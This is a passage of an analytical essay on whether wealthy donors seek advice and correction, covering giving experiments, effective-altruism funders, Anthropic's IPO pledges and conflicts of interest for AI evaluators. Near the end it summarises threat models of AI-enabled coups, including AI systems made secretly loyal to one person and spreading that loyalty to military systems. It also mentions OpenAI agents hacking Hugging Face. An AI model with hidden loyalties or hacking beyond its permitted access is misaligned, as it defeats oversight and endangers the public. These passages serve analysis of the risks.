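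The choices were mostly hypothetical, so little real money was at stake, which could make people look more high-minded or more careless than they are. The result is also easy to overstate. Picking at random among 18 options would find the best charity about 6% of the time, so a third is well above chance. The experiments show that many people use ratings when they get them for free, but that even more would rather follow their own preferences.

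In supplementary experiments in the same paper, people were significantly more likely to choose the most effective charity when all the options served similar causes. This fits the distinction between evidential and moral correction. It seems easier to accept advice about how to treat a disease than advice to care about a different problem.

But even within one field, donors don't always give where their money does the most. In *Warm Glow, Information, and Inefficient Charitable Giving*, Null had more than 200 real donors divide a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities. Most gave to more than one development charity, even though the charities had similar missions and some came with more generous matching funds. If one charity gets two dollars in matching funds for each dollar given and another gets one, a donor who splits $100 equally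 between them raises $250, instead of the $300 they would raise by giving it all to the first. Donors who doubt their views about who matters morally may have good reasons to split a budget, as Karnofsky argued, but those reasons hardly apply to two charities doing nearly the same thing.

The last two studies by Berman and colleagues come closest to showing what might make a person want correction. In one, 419 people in Britain imagined giving money to a department of a medical research centre, either as a donor living nearby or as the centre's president. Without ratings, the role made no difference. When the ratings put arthritis above heart disease and cancer, those playing the president were much more likely than those playing the donor to pick a higher-rated department. In the other, 227 people judged a man who had funded the lowest-rated department. They thought less of his decision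 in either role, but were much harsher when he was president.

People usually seem to think that someone spending an institution's money owes others a good decision, while a donor spending her own may please herself. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) reviewed the psychology of ineffective giving and think this view may be the most fundamental obstacle to effective giving. They compare the typical donor to someone choosing a restaurant. If they are right, the donors who want correction are those who treat their fortune as though it belonged to somebody else. Tuna did something like this when she left her job to work on the couple's giving full-time. But feeling answerable does not always make a donor more open to advice. Moskovitz refused some grants because he felt responsible for the people who would receive them.

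### The rich like to have a say

Researchers know much less about rich donors, mainly because it's hard to get them into a laboratory. In *Getting the Rich and Powerful to Give* (2019), Judd Kessler, Katherine Milkman and Yiwei Zhang instead used the University of Pennsylvania's annual appeal. At the end of 2013, they sent letters to 32,174 graduates who had given before. Every reply card listed four priorities, such as financial aid for students. On half of the cards, they also asked the graduate to tick the one that mattered most to them.

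The researchers classed 1,609 graduates as rich, because they lived in areas where the typical household earned more than $190,375 a year, and 1,177 as powerful, because they sat on a company's board. The tick-box did not make either group more likely to give. But among those who gave, the average gift rose from $192 to $463 for rich graduates and from $158 to $714 for powerful graduates. The tick-box made no clear difference to everyone else's giving. The university treated all the gifts as unrestricted money, whatever the donors had ticked.

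Kessler and colleagues describe the effect as large and stable, but very few people produced it. Their response rates imply about 29 rich givers with the tick-box and 24 without, and only 11 and 14 respectively among powerful graduates. The researchers capped the largest gifts to check whether a few of them explained the results. Most of the results held, but under the strictest cap the effect on total giving by powerful graduates was no longer statistically significant. The typical "rich" graduate was comfortable by ordinary standards but far from a billionaire.

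If the finding is right, it's awkward for anyone who hopes to correct wealthy donors, because these graduates gave more when asked for their opinion. Perhaps that is why Coefficient Giving offers menus of grants, and why Tallinn's recommenders advise him without binding him. However, the tick-box only let the graduates choose among four things the university already wanted to fund, and nobody told them their choice was wrong. The question may also have raised giving simply by making them think harder about their gift, as Kessler and colleagues acknowledge.

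GiveWell's donors behave differently. Most of the money GiveWell raises comes from very rich people, and donors let GiveWell choose the charity for nearly all of it. These donors had already chosen GiveWell, so they don't represent rich people in general, but they show that some rich people will give up the choice that the graduates apparently enjoyed making.

*Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (2015), by Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy, reports an experiment in which people with at least €1 million in the bank decided how to share a sum of money with another person. When the other person was poor and had to accept whatever they offered, the millionaires gave more than participants in any earlier study of this kind. They were less generous when the other person could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The millionaires may have treated the first situation as charity and the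 second as a negotiation. Whatever the reason, how generous people are is a poor guide to how they respond when someone can object.

Surveys of affluent Americans mostly measure how much they give. According to Bank of America's *Navigating change with purpose*, 81% of affluent households gave to charity in 2024, down from 91% in 2015. Those that gave donated $33,219 on average, more than ten times as much as the general population. *Affluent Americans Increase Donations by thirty percent Over Past Decade* (Bank of America, 2025) reports that total giving by affluent households rose by more than 30% over the same period. Bailey's *How Affluent Americans Give* describes their giving as more concentrated as a result. Fewer households therefore decide where the money goes, but the amounts don't show whether those households check what their gifts achieve. The 3% in the 2012 survey is still more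 informative, though it is old and covers donors generally.

### Two traits that seldom go together

Lucius Caviola, a psychologist who co-wrote the 2021 review, later studied with other colleagues what makes people sympathetic to effective altruism. They identified two traits. Expansive altruism is a willingness to make real sacrifices for others, including people far away. Effectiveness-focus is a preference for whatever helps most over whatever feels most appealing. The two traits were only weakly related, so a kind person is not much more likely than anyone else to want to compare charities.

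This would help explain why correction-seeking donors are scarce. If each trait were strong in one person in ten, and the two were unrelated, only one person in a hundred would be strong in both. A donor with only wide concern may give generously to whatever moves her, while someone with only the focus on effectiveness may be an excellent investor who would dismiss the idea of giving away half his fortune.

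The two traits also roughly match the two kinds of correction. A focus on effectiveness should make a donor welcome evidence about what works, and wide concern for others should make it easier to accept an argument that somebody else matters morally too. But a person can score highly on both and still refuse to reconsider. An effective altruist who has settled on global health may be as firmly attached to it as Lucas is to illustration, and has better arguments for it.

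Questionnaires given mostly to ordinary people measure these traits, and the scores predict sympathy with a set of ideas. Nobody has given the questionnaires to a large group of billionaires and then tracked how they responded to advice. Assigning Tuna high scores on both traits based on her career would only repeat what people already know about her.

### What the donors' own stories have in common

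Tuna and Moskovitz got rich early, had no charitable cause, read a persuasive book and had a trusted adviser nearby. Each of these could plausibly matter.

Moskovitz was in his twenties when Facebook made him a billionaire. A donor that age has decades to find out how his grants turned out, and if Niehaus's model is right, expecting to find out is a reason to want good advice. Niehaus also conjectures that people who have made a gift want to believe it worked, and so make another. A young donor has fewer past gifts to defend, and someone who has never given much has none. This may be the best explanation of why having no prior cause matters, and it would apply to moral as well as evidential correction.

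A reader persuaded by Singer's *The Life You Can Save* wants to do something but doesn't yet know what, which is close to wanting whatever is best. She then needs someone to ask. GiveWell was only four years old when Tuna joined its board in 2011, and a donor who felt the same way in 1995 would have found nobody doing GiveWell's kind of work. This supports Tuna's view that lack of help holds donors back.

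Persuasive writing also influenced Tallinn, who became worried about AI after reading essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But he chose his main cause before he built a system for getting advice, and the recommenders help him pursue it. Having no prior cause may therefore matter more for donors who want advice on which problem to work on than for those who want help with a problem they have already chosen.

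Sam Bankman-Fried shared nearly all of these circumstances. As a student he met MacAskill, who persuaded him that he could do good by earning money to give away. He got rich in his twenties and had philosophers to advise him, but he still committed fraud.

Three or four life stories can suggest explanations but can't test them. Plenty of people have become rich young in Silicon Valley without a favourite cause, Singer's book is widely sold, and the Giving Pledge offers its signers experts and learning sessions. To find out whether these circumstances matter, someone would have to count the people who had them but went on to fund a museum, or nothing at all, and nobody has done this. The stories also aren't neutral evidence, because donors tell them years later, often in interviews meant to encourage others. Tuna, for example, chairs an organisation that gives advice, so she has some reason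 to believe that a lack of advice was the problem.

The experiments have proper comparison groups, but the participants were students, online workers, university graduates and ordinary donors, and the sums were small. None of the experiments tested how a rich person responds to being told that a favourite cause is a mistake. They do count against the idea that lack of help explains everything, because many people who saw ratings still chose something else. But a sizeable minority did use the ratings, and for them Tuna's explanation could be right.

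### MacKenzie Scott and the Arnolds

The novelist MacKenzie Scott received her fortune in Amazon shares when she and Jeff Bezos divorced in 2019. By the end of 2025 she had given away more than $26 billion, usually in large, unrestricted gifts with few reporting requirements. In her essay *Seeding by Ceding* (2021), she wrote that it would be better if so much wealth were not in so few hands, and that other people are best placed to design the solutions. Her advisers look for promising organisations, often without telling them, and the recipients decide how to spend the money.

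Scott defers a great deal to the charities she funds. If a housing charity knows that its tenants need legal help more than new kitchens, it can pay for lawyers without persuading her first. This comes closer than most philanthropy to what critics such as Wenar ask for, because people nearer the problem make the decisions. When she held an open call for small community organisations, applicants scored each other's proposals before outside experts reviewed the best ones. In March 2024 she gave $640 million to 361 of the applicants, far more than she had planned.

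But her recipients can correct her only about how to do their own work. A housing charity that came to believe her money would do more good if spent on bed nets would not return her donation, and no one else in the arrangement is responsible for telling her so. Light reporting also means she hears less about failures. In Niehaus's model this would leave her free to imagine the best, but she has a much more respectable reason for asking for so little. Reports take up time that charities could spend on their work, and a funder who demands a lot of them can end up running the charity from a distance.

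Laura and John Arnold do almost the reverse. John made his money trading natural gas, first at Enron and then at his own hedge fund, and retired at 38. Their organisation, Arnold Ventures, works mainly on American public policy, including criminal justice, health care and education. It pays for randomised trials of social programmes, including some that may turn out not to work. The Arnolds also funded a project that tried to repeat 100 published psychology experiments. Only 36% of the repeats found statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals. The Arnolds had therefore funded public evidence that many findings they might have relied on were weak.

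The donor in Niehaus's model would never buy such information, since it arrives after the work is done and can only disappoint. The Arnolds are a good example of donors who seek evidential correction, perhaps the best among those who signed the Giving Pledge in its first year. But they chose their fields themselves, and their trials compare ways of reducing reoffending or improving schools. A trial of a policing programme can't show that the money should have gone to malaria.

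Tuna and Moskovitz asked an adviser to help choose the fields, which neither Scott nor the Arnolds did to nearly the same extent. That makes them more open to correction on the important question of which fields to fund, but not on every question. Scott's recipients have more freedom than most of Good Ventures' grantees, and the Arnolds have spent heavily on finding out whether published research can be trusted. A questionnaire that gave each donor a single score for openness would not show that they want to hear about different mistakes.

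## How much wealth is under outside advice, before and after the AI boom

Nobody keeps a register of rich people who ask others to find fault with their giving, but a rough estimate is possible because the largest give through organisations that publish their totals. In 2025 the money under outside advice came to about 2% of what billionaires gave away, and about 0.1% of what their fortunes earned. Both shares have roughly doubled since. New AI fortunes could raise them much further if their owners take outside advice.

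### The sums for 2025

In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' combined wealth at around $16 trillion. If it earns 5% a year after inflation, its owners could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million of Amazon stock in 2026 (John, 2026), about 3% of what his $377 billion would earn at the same rate.

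Coefficient Giving directed a little over $1 billion in 2025, which gives:

- $1 billion ÷ $50 billion = 2% of billionaires' giving
- $1 billion ÷ $800 billion = 0.125%, or about 0.1%, of their investment income

GiveWell made $418 million of grants in the same year, but adding them to Coefficient Giving's billion would count some grants twice, because the billion already includes the grants Coefficient Giving makes on GiveWell's recommendation.

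Leaving out GiveWell misses rich donors who use it but have no connection to Coefficient Giving. Donors who gave GiveWell at least $1 million each supplied $360 million in its latest year. The 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn set up, adds $34 million. Even if none of this overlaps with Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, the total is only $1.4 billion.

Including MacKenzie Scott changes the estimate far more. She gave away over $7 billion in 2025, by John's account, and defers heavily to the charities she funds.

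| What counts as money under advice in 2025 | Amount | Share of billionaires' giving | Share of their income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving only | $1.0 billion | 2% | 0.13% |
| Plus GiveWell's largest donors and Tallinn's round | $1.4 billion | 3% | 0.17% |
| Plus MacKenzie Scott | $8.4 billion | 17% | 1.1% |

Scott belongs in the count only if deferring to recipients is enough. If the donor has to ask which problems deserve the money, 2% to 3% is the better estimate.

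The 2% estimate could still be too low, because it leaves out clients of Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge who give directly, and anyone whose foundation staff privately talk them out of decisions. It could also be too high, because it counts all the money that passes through an adviser, including money that would have gone to the same place anyway. Most of the 2% comes from one married couple, since Good Ventures supplied about four-fifths of Coefficient Giving's total.

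Counting everything that rich people give through intermediaries would produce a much bigger number. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the biggest donors prefer intermediaries to supporting charities directly, and argues that this leaves them accountable to almost no one. But intermediaries don't necessarily give advice. A donor-advised fund, for example, can hold a fortune for decades and send it wherever the donor says.

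### The jump in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety and security in 2025 and expected in September to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its grants to prevent biological disasters had grown from $65 million to more than $150 million. Adding the $1 billion it promised for GiveWell's recommendations gives

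$1 billion + $0.15 billion + $1 billion = $2.15 billion

or about 4% of billionaires' giving and 0.3% of their income.

This leaves out farm animals, housing and scientific research, so the true total is probably higher. But the GiveWell part is money promised, and by 30 November Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommended grants for 2026, worth $373 million, Reid reports. If the GiveWell part includes only those grants, the total is about $1.5 billion and the share is 3%.

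GiveWell's forecast of about $1 billion in grants for 2026 can't be added here either. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) points out that Coefficient Giving's promise is roughly the size of that whole forecast. The overlap will get harder to spot from 2027, when $2 billion for malaria goes to GiveWell first and could appear in both organisations' totals.

The billionaire figures are also becoming outdated. If billionaires' wealth has grown to $20 trillion, their income at 5% is $1 trillion, and the 2026 share of income falls back to about 0.2%.

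In July Coefficient Giving called its increase in funding for GiveWell a "one-off surge", but four months later it promised $3.5 billion more. If it keeps its AI and biosecurity grants steady in 2027 and pays out half the malaria money that year, it will direct at least $3.6 billion, or 7% of what billionaires give now.

That forecast already depends on the AI boom. Coefficient Giving said it made its July decision because it expected more money later, though it said the money might well never arrive. Its expectation rested on the value of "some extremely volatile assets", which it didn't name. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), a spokesperson told *The New York Times* that in 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit, which they have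 not named, so as not to profit personally.

Growth has also changed how carefully advisers review grants. A typical grant for AI safety or biosecurity now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Lighter review may be the right choice if time is short, and Coefficient Giving says staff time limits its growth. But donors who follow the advice now rely on fewer people to catch mistakes.

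### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares to philanthropy. They hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, so the pledge was worth

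1.69 billion × $83 × 80% = $112 billion

The same pledge was worth about $79 billion at the company's last private share price, in October, and $118 billion at the closing price on 23 November. None of the founders had pledged more in between.

Anthropic describes the pledges in its listing documents as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. No one can enforce the pledges, and the Giving Pledge, which is also unenforceable, has a poor record of prompt giving.

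The founders can give away most of their stock without giving up their votes. Together they hold 50.1% of the voting power on most shareholder questions through a special share owned by a company called the Founder LLC. A founder stays in the Founder LLC, and helps decide how that share votes, as long as he or she keeps 2% of the ordinary shares held at the listing. Someone with an average stake could give away all but about $400 million of stock and have the same say as before. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint most of the board, which limits what the founders' votes can achieve.

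This arrangement probably makes the pledge easier to keep, since losing control of a company is one of the main reasons founders put off giving. But the pledge covers only money, so a founder who takes advice on giving away $16 billion has not committed to taking advice on how to vote.

About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff have pledged shares too. The company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges and one for each that a newer employee pledges, so a $1 million pledge becomes $4 million or $2 million for charity. Other shareholders bear the cost, as Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. At $95 a share, employees had pledged $23 billion and would draw $53 billion in matching stock, according to a *TechCrunch* estimate reported by Canelakes. The average match is then 2.3 to 1, which implies that about two-thirds of the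 pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate. Spread over half the staff, the pledges would average around $9 million per person before the match, though some of the stock may belong to people who have left.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company it wholly owns, and its board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the fund could make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and that Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying.

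| Promise | Value at $83 a share | When the money can start to move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Mostly up to a year after the listing |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has given no timetable |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $66 billion | Mostly up to 180 days after the listing |

The rows add up to $248 billion, about five years of giving by all the world's billionaires.

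A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and can appoint its board. Olson puts the stake at about $130 billion. That implies a value of $500 billion for OpenAI, a third of Anthropic's, so the figure may well be out of date. Each additional $100 billion in OpenAI's value would add $26 billion to the stake. Because the foundation already owns this wealth, it can reach charity without any founder keeping a promise, but the foundation's directors still have to decide to spend it.

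### From promises to yearly giving

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Berger projected about $40 billion, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. His projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

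A rough check gives a similar number. Anthropic's $248 billion, given out evenly over ten years, would be about $25 billion a year. If the OpenAI Foundation paid out 5% of its stake each year, the rate American law sets for private foundations, it would add $6.5 billion, for a total of around $31 billion a year. This assumes that the share prices hold, that nobody revokes a pledge, and that donors who have never given on this scale can do so within a decade.

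Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) divides the uncertainty about future global health funding into three factors: the value of the assets, the share of them that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that which goes to global health. Because these factors are multiplied together, if each turned out to be half what a planner expected, only an eighth of the expected money would be available. Coefficient Giving thinks the funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero.

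The new money will raise the share of giving under advice only if more than about 4% of it passes through advisers, which is the current share. The table starts with the $50 billion that billionaires already give and the $2.15 billion under advice, adds $37 billion a year in new money, and varies how much of the new money passes through evaluators or advisers.

| Share of new money under advice | Total under advice | Share of all giving | Share of billionaires' present income |
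| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | $3.6 billion | 4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | $11.4 billion | 13% | 1.4% |
| 50% | $20.7 billion | 24% | 2.6% |

These percentages are slightly unfair to billionaires, because some of the new donors will be Anthropic employees with a few million dollars. Even in the last row, about three-quarters of the giving would happen without an outside adviser. Even if all the new money came from billionaires, about 89% of their current income would not go to charity.

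### Reasons to expect a large share

Several of Anthropic's founders have been interested in charity evaluation since before they were rich. Pollard reports that Amodei, the chief executive, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, talked as doctoral students about how to find the charities that do the most good.

In 2010 Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog about where to give $10,000. He leaned towards a tuberculosis charity over one that vaccinated African children, because he thought an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's. GiveWell's staff still ranked adults above children in early 2019. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that Amodei later changed his mind. This was a moral correction if he revised the value he put on an infant's life, and an evidential one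 if he only learned more about the two charities.

Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Dario Amodei and another founder, Jack Clark, have signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Coefficient Giving invites anyone who wants to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, which suits engineers who have money but no time to research charities.

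Shultz sees these ties as the problem. He thinks effective altruists believe they know better than everyone else where their riches should go, and that their giving ends up not so different from other rich people's pet causes. The criticism fits a donor who settled on AI safety years ago and has not reconsidered, but not one who accepts GiveWell's choices.

### Reasons to expect a small one

The same people have publicly kept their distance from effective altruism. Dario Amodei said in 2023 that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist, though he was sympathetic to much of it, and Daniela Amodei called the term a bit outdated in 2025. They also have a political reason for caution. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, recently circulated Dario Amodei's remark about infants as one of the "insane beliefs" behind Anthropic's giving. Amodei had been thinking aloud about a hard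 question and then changed his mind, but 16 years later Budowich used the abandoned view against him. A founder might reasonably conclude that it is safer to take advice in private.

Interest in effective altruism among Anthropic's staff may be narrower than the company's reputation suggests. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from four rival AI companies combined. But that is well under 1% of the present staff, and three of them were recruiters. More employees must sympathise with effective altruism than attend its conferences, since attending one is a much stronger sign of interest than using GiveWell's website, but nobody has measured how many.

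Early gifts and plans don't appear to follow evaluators' advice. Anthropic has promised $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter, the charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme. The treasury secretary has said that at least one founder will give to Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for American children. The company chose the San Francisco recipients, so those gifts are weak evidence of how individual employees will give.

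The advisers also face delays. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and most founders' shares could stay locked up until November. The stock may then go into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for paying it out. David Callahan, editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years because they are busy. He expects Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually. So does Wenar, despite his criticism of effective altruists, and he described them as smart and morally motivated. The philosopher Émile Torres, another critic, is more doubtful and points out that people's values drift.

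Thousands of donors will make these decisions, and they won't all ask the same people for advice. Berger doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to be overwhelmingly dominant. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects midsize donors to matter most for animal charities. That could be good for causes like his, which lost Good Ventures' support in 2024, because a hundred donors are unlikely to all withdraw at once.

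A quarter of the new money seems a reasonable guess for the share that will come under outside advice, with a wide margin either way. Half would require most of the founders to hand over real control of their giving, and none has said publicly that they will. A few per cent would mean that years of friendship with evaluators, and a matching scheme that introduces every new employee to charitable giving, had made hardly any difference.

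Not all of the advised money will reflect a correction in the donor's views, either. Many people joined Anthropic because they already feared what AI might do. If one of them gives to AI safety through a Coefficient Giving fund, the adviser may improve the choice of grants, but the donor chose the cause years earlier. Correction would be easier to see if an AI researcher asked where to give and ended up funding vaccines.

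### When AI money pays AI's critics

Taking stock from Anthropic employees creates a conflict of interest for groups that judge AI companies, though not for a malaria charity. Suppose an evaluator finds that one of Anthropic's models is dangerous. If it publishes the finding and the share price falls by 10%, the promises in the table above lose about $25 billion in value, and the evaluator's donors become poorer. Knowing that next year's budget depends on those donors can influence the evaluator's staff even if nobody threatens them.

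Donors can cause the same bias unintentionally by funding critics they find reasonable. A commenter on a forum for effective altruists predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. She has a stake in the complaint, and a funder could turn down PauseAI because it doubts that protests work. But outsiders can't tell which reason is the real one, and that doubt alone harms a group that depends on public trust.

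Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. The February 2026 version of its safety policy recommends that the big AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, soon pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares can satisfy the rule while depending on donations from people who own many.

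METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said that in practice it has usually been stricter, turning down donations to protect both its impartiality and the appearance of it. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, does accept money from the large AI companies. Transformer found no published policy on donations from AI company employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Transformer has a potential conflict of interest of its own, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

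Refusing has drawbacks because there are few alternatives. Coefficient Giving has conceded that it holds a concentrated share of philanthropic money for AI safety, and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. As Transformer points out, that won't happen if Anthropic's employees hand their decisions to Coefficient Giving. If more donors took advice, more money would then follow one adviser's judgment, including its mistakes.

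METR's rule is also hard to apply when money arrives indirectly. Redwood Research is a nonprofit laboratory whose chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. That funding would link Redwood to AI wealth even if no AI company funded it directly, because Coefficient Giving's main donors invested early in Anthropic and its plans depend partly on volatile assets. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

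Coefficient Giving has invested in AI and biosecurity and has promised future equity from those investments to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The promise avoids the conflict for that part of the money, because the charity gives no opinions on AI, but the conflict remains for groups that have to give opinions on it.

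Those groups could reduce their dependence by taking several years of funding at once and selling any donated shares immediately. Their budgets would no longer rise and fall with the companies they judge, though they would still want more gifts. A group that wanted to follow METR's rule strictly would also have to ask every pooled fund whose money it was passing on, and many donors give through such funds to stay anonymous.

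## Whether today's donors are a guide to those who will hold power after transformative AI

Tuna, Moskovitz and Tallinn asked for correction on their donations. Someone who holds power after transformative AI may decide who governs, what the most capable AI systems are used for and, if people ever settle other star systems, what they build there. Good advice would have to influence those decisions to have the effect optimists hope for. How much we can learn about such a person from these donors depends partly on who that person is.

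### Who might hold power

The founders and large shareholders of AI companies are obvious candidates to hold power after transformative AI, and there may be very few of them. Anthropic's seven founders hold a majority of the votes on most shareholder questions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that a small group's judgments on safety, access and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years. Other owners of capital would also gain if AI replaced workers and the money once paid in wages went to whoever owned the machines.

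Heads of state could gain as much. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar warns that developers might train military AI systems to obey an official instead of the law. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes, but that reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue.

A small group might also seize control, a danger that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar analysed in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Plotters have always needed many people to help or at least stand aside, but with a large enough AI workforce they might need hardly anyone. Developers could make AI systems secretly loyal to one person, and those systems could pass that loyalty on to the systems they help build, eventually including those used by an army.

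Power could also stay spread out. If several companies kept pace with each other, competition could give most people access to very capable AI, and the technology might make direct democracy easier. But elections alone would not keep power spread out. In a scenario from an 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar, people grow richer and keep voting while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what voters believe.

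Today's donors most resemble the owners of AI companies, and the two groups overlap, since Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. The donors are a poorer guide to heads of state, who have usually spent decades competing for office, and a very poor guide to someone who seizes control, because a person willing to overrule a whole country has already shown that he disregards objections. If power stays with the public, the people in Berman and colleagues' experiments are a better guide than wealthy donors. About a third of them picked the top-rated charity when they could see the ratings for free.

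### From giving to governing

An optimist might argue that some very rich people ask where they are going wrong, that future holders of power will be much like them, and that some of those holders will therefore seek and follow advice on using their power. This argument can fail at several points.

The donors chose to take advice, and we know about them because they did. Money given on outside advice came to about 2% of what billionaires gave away in 2025, and most of it came from one couple. The share of billionaires who seek correction is probably well below 2%, because 2% of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires would be 60 people, and it would be hard to name even 20 who do.

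The way people reach power may lower the share further. Donors who give away their fortunes have less influence afterwards than those who keep their money and votes. According to Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, many ways of concentrating power also tend to select for bad people.

The donors also took advice on money they had already decided to give away. Tuna meant to donate hers whatever the cause, so learning that malaria nets did more good than tracking asteroids did not require her to give up anything she wanted to keep. Suppose an adviser tells a ruler that his country would do better if he held an election he was likely to lose. If he takes that advice, he could lose everything he has worked for.

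The donors' record was worse when correction threatened something they cared about. Moskovitz stopped funding some groups when answering for them became too unpleasant, and Bankman-Fried kept his philanthropic advisers out of his exchange's business. MacKenzie Scott, who would prefer wealth to be less concentrated, is a more hopeful case. But she still decides who gets her money, and she has never had to give up political or military power.

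Another difference is the kind of correction needed. Nearly all the corrections that donors have accepted concerned facts, such as how many children malaria kills in Chad. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with very different moral outlooks agree on health and wealth today partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will have to decide what is worth having for its own sake, and they may stop agreeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people walking from the same spot, who must still be close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. A ruler with superintelligent advisers would have few factual mistakes left to correct, so nearly all the remaining advice would be moral, which donors have seldom asked for.

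Even two rulers who sincerely wanted moral correction might reach different conclusions. If there are no objective moral truths, their conclusions will depend on their starting views and how they chose to reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians (who want the greatest total happiness). They could still disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of mind produces them most efficiently. If there are objective moral truths, honest inquirers are more likely to agree, but the right answer may seem so alien that people refuse to act on it. Some philosophers think that believing something is right automatically gives a person a motive to do it. A ruler who expected this might avoid hearing the argument, much as people avoid lectures on how much they ought to give to charity.

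No adviser can compel a donor, as Good Ventures showed when it withdrew from several causes in 2024. A ruler would be even freer. Moskovitz still faced critics on a public forum, and other funders could take over some of the work he dropped. A dictator could silence critics, and there might be nobody else with enough power to take over the work he abandoned. In its work on moral diversity, Forethought predicts that a lone ruler might hear only from people who depend on him completely and dare not argue.

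People can bind themselves in advance, though. One option in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* is for donors to give control of their money irrevocably to independent foundations with fixed constitutions. In their essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible, so a future ruler could make a promise he could not break. But he would already have to want correction when he signed. That is most likely before he has much power, when he may still fear what a rival would do with it.

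### What cheap advice could change

Tuna blamed the scarcity of donors like her on a lack of help, an obstacle AI could remove almost entirely. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI eventually to reason about ethics better than any human can. They imagine one person running billions of simulations of what he would think after reflecting for millions of years, each from a different starting point. Someone in power would not need to find an evaluator like GiveWell or read its spreadsheets, and an AI could tell him in private that he was wrong.

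Advice might change what a head of state does even if he never decides to seek correction. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill predicted that people will hand more and more decisions to AI systems as they come to trust them. He thinks many people lack very strong views on many of these matters and will be happy for an adviser to guide them. This is more hopeful than his 2025 essay with Moorhouse, which emphasised that people would not want to follow moral advice. Both could be right, because a head of state who would never question his deepest values might still let an AI draft his policy on digital minds if he had not thought about the subject.

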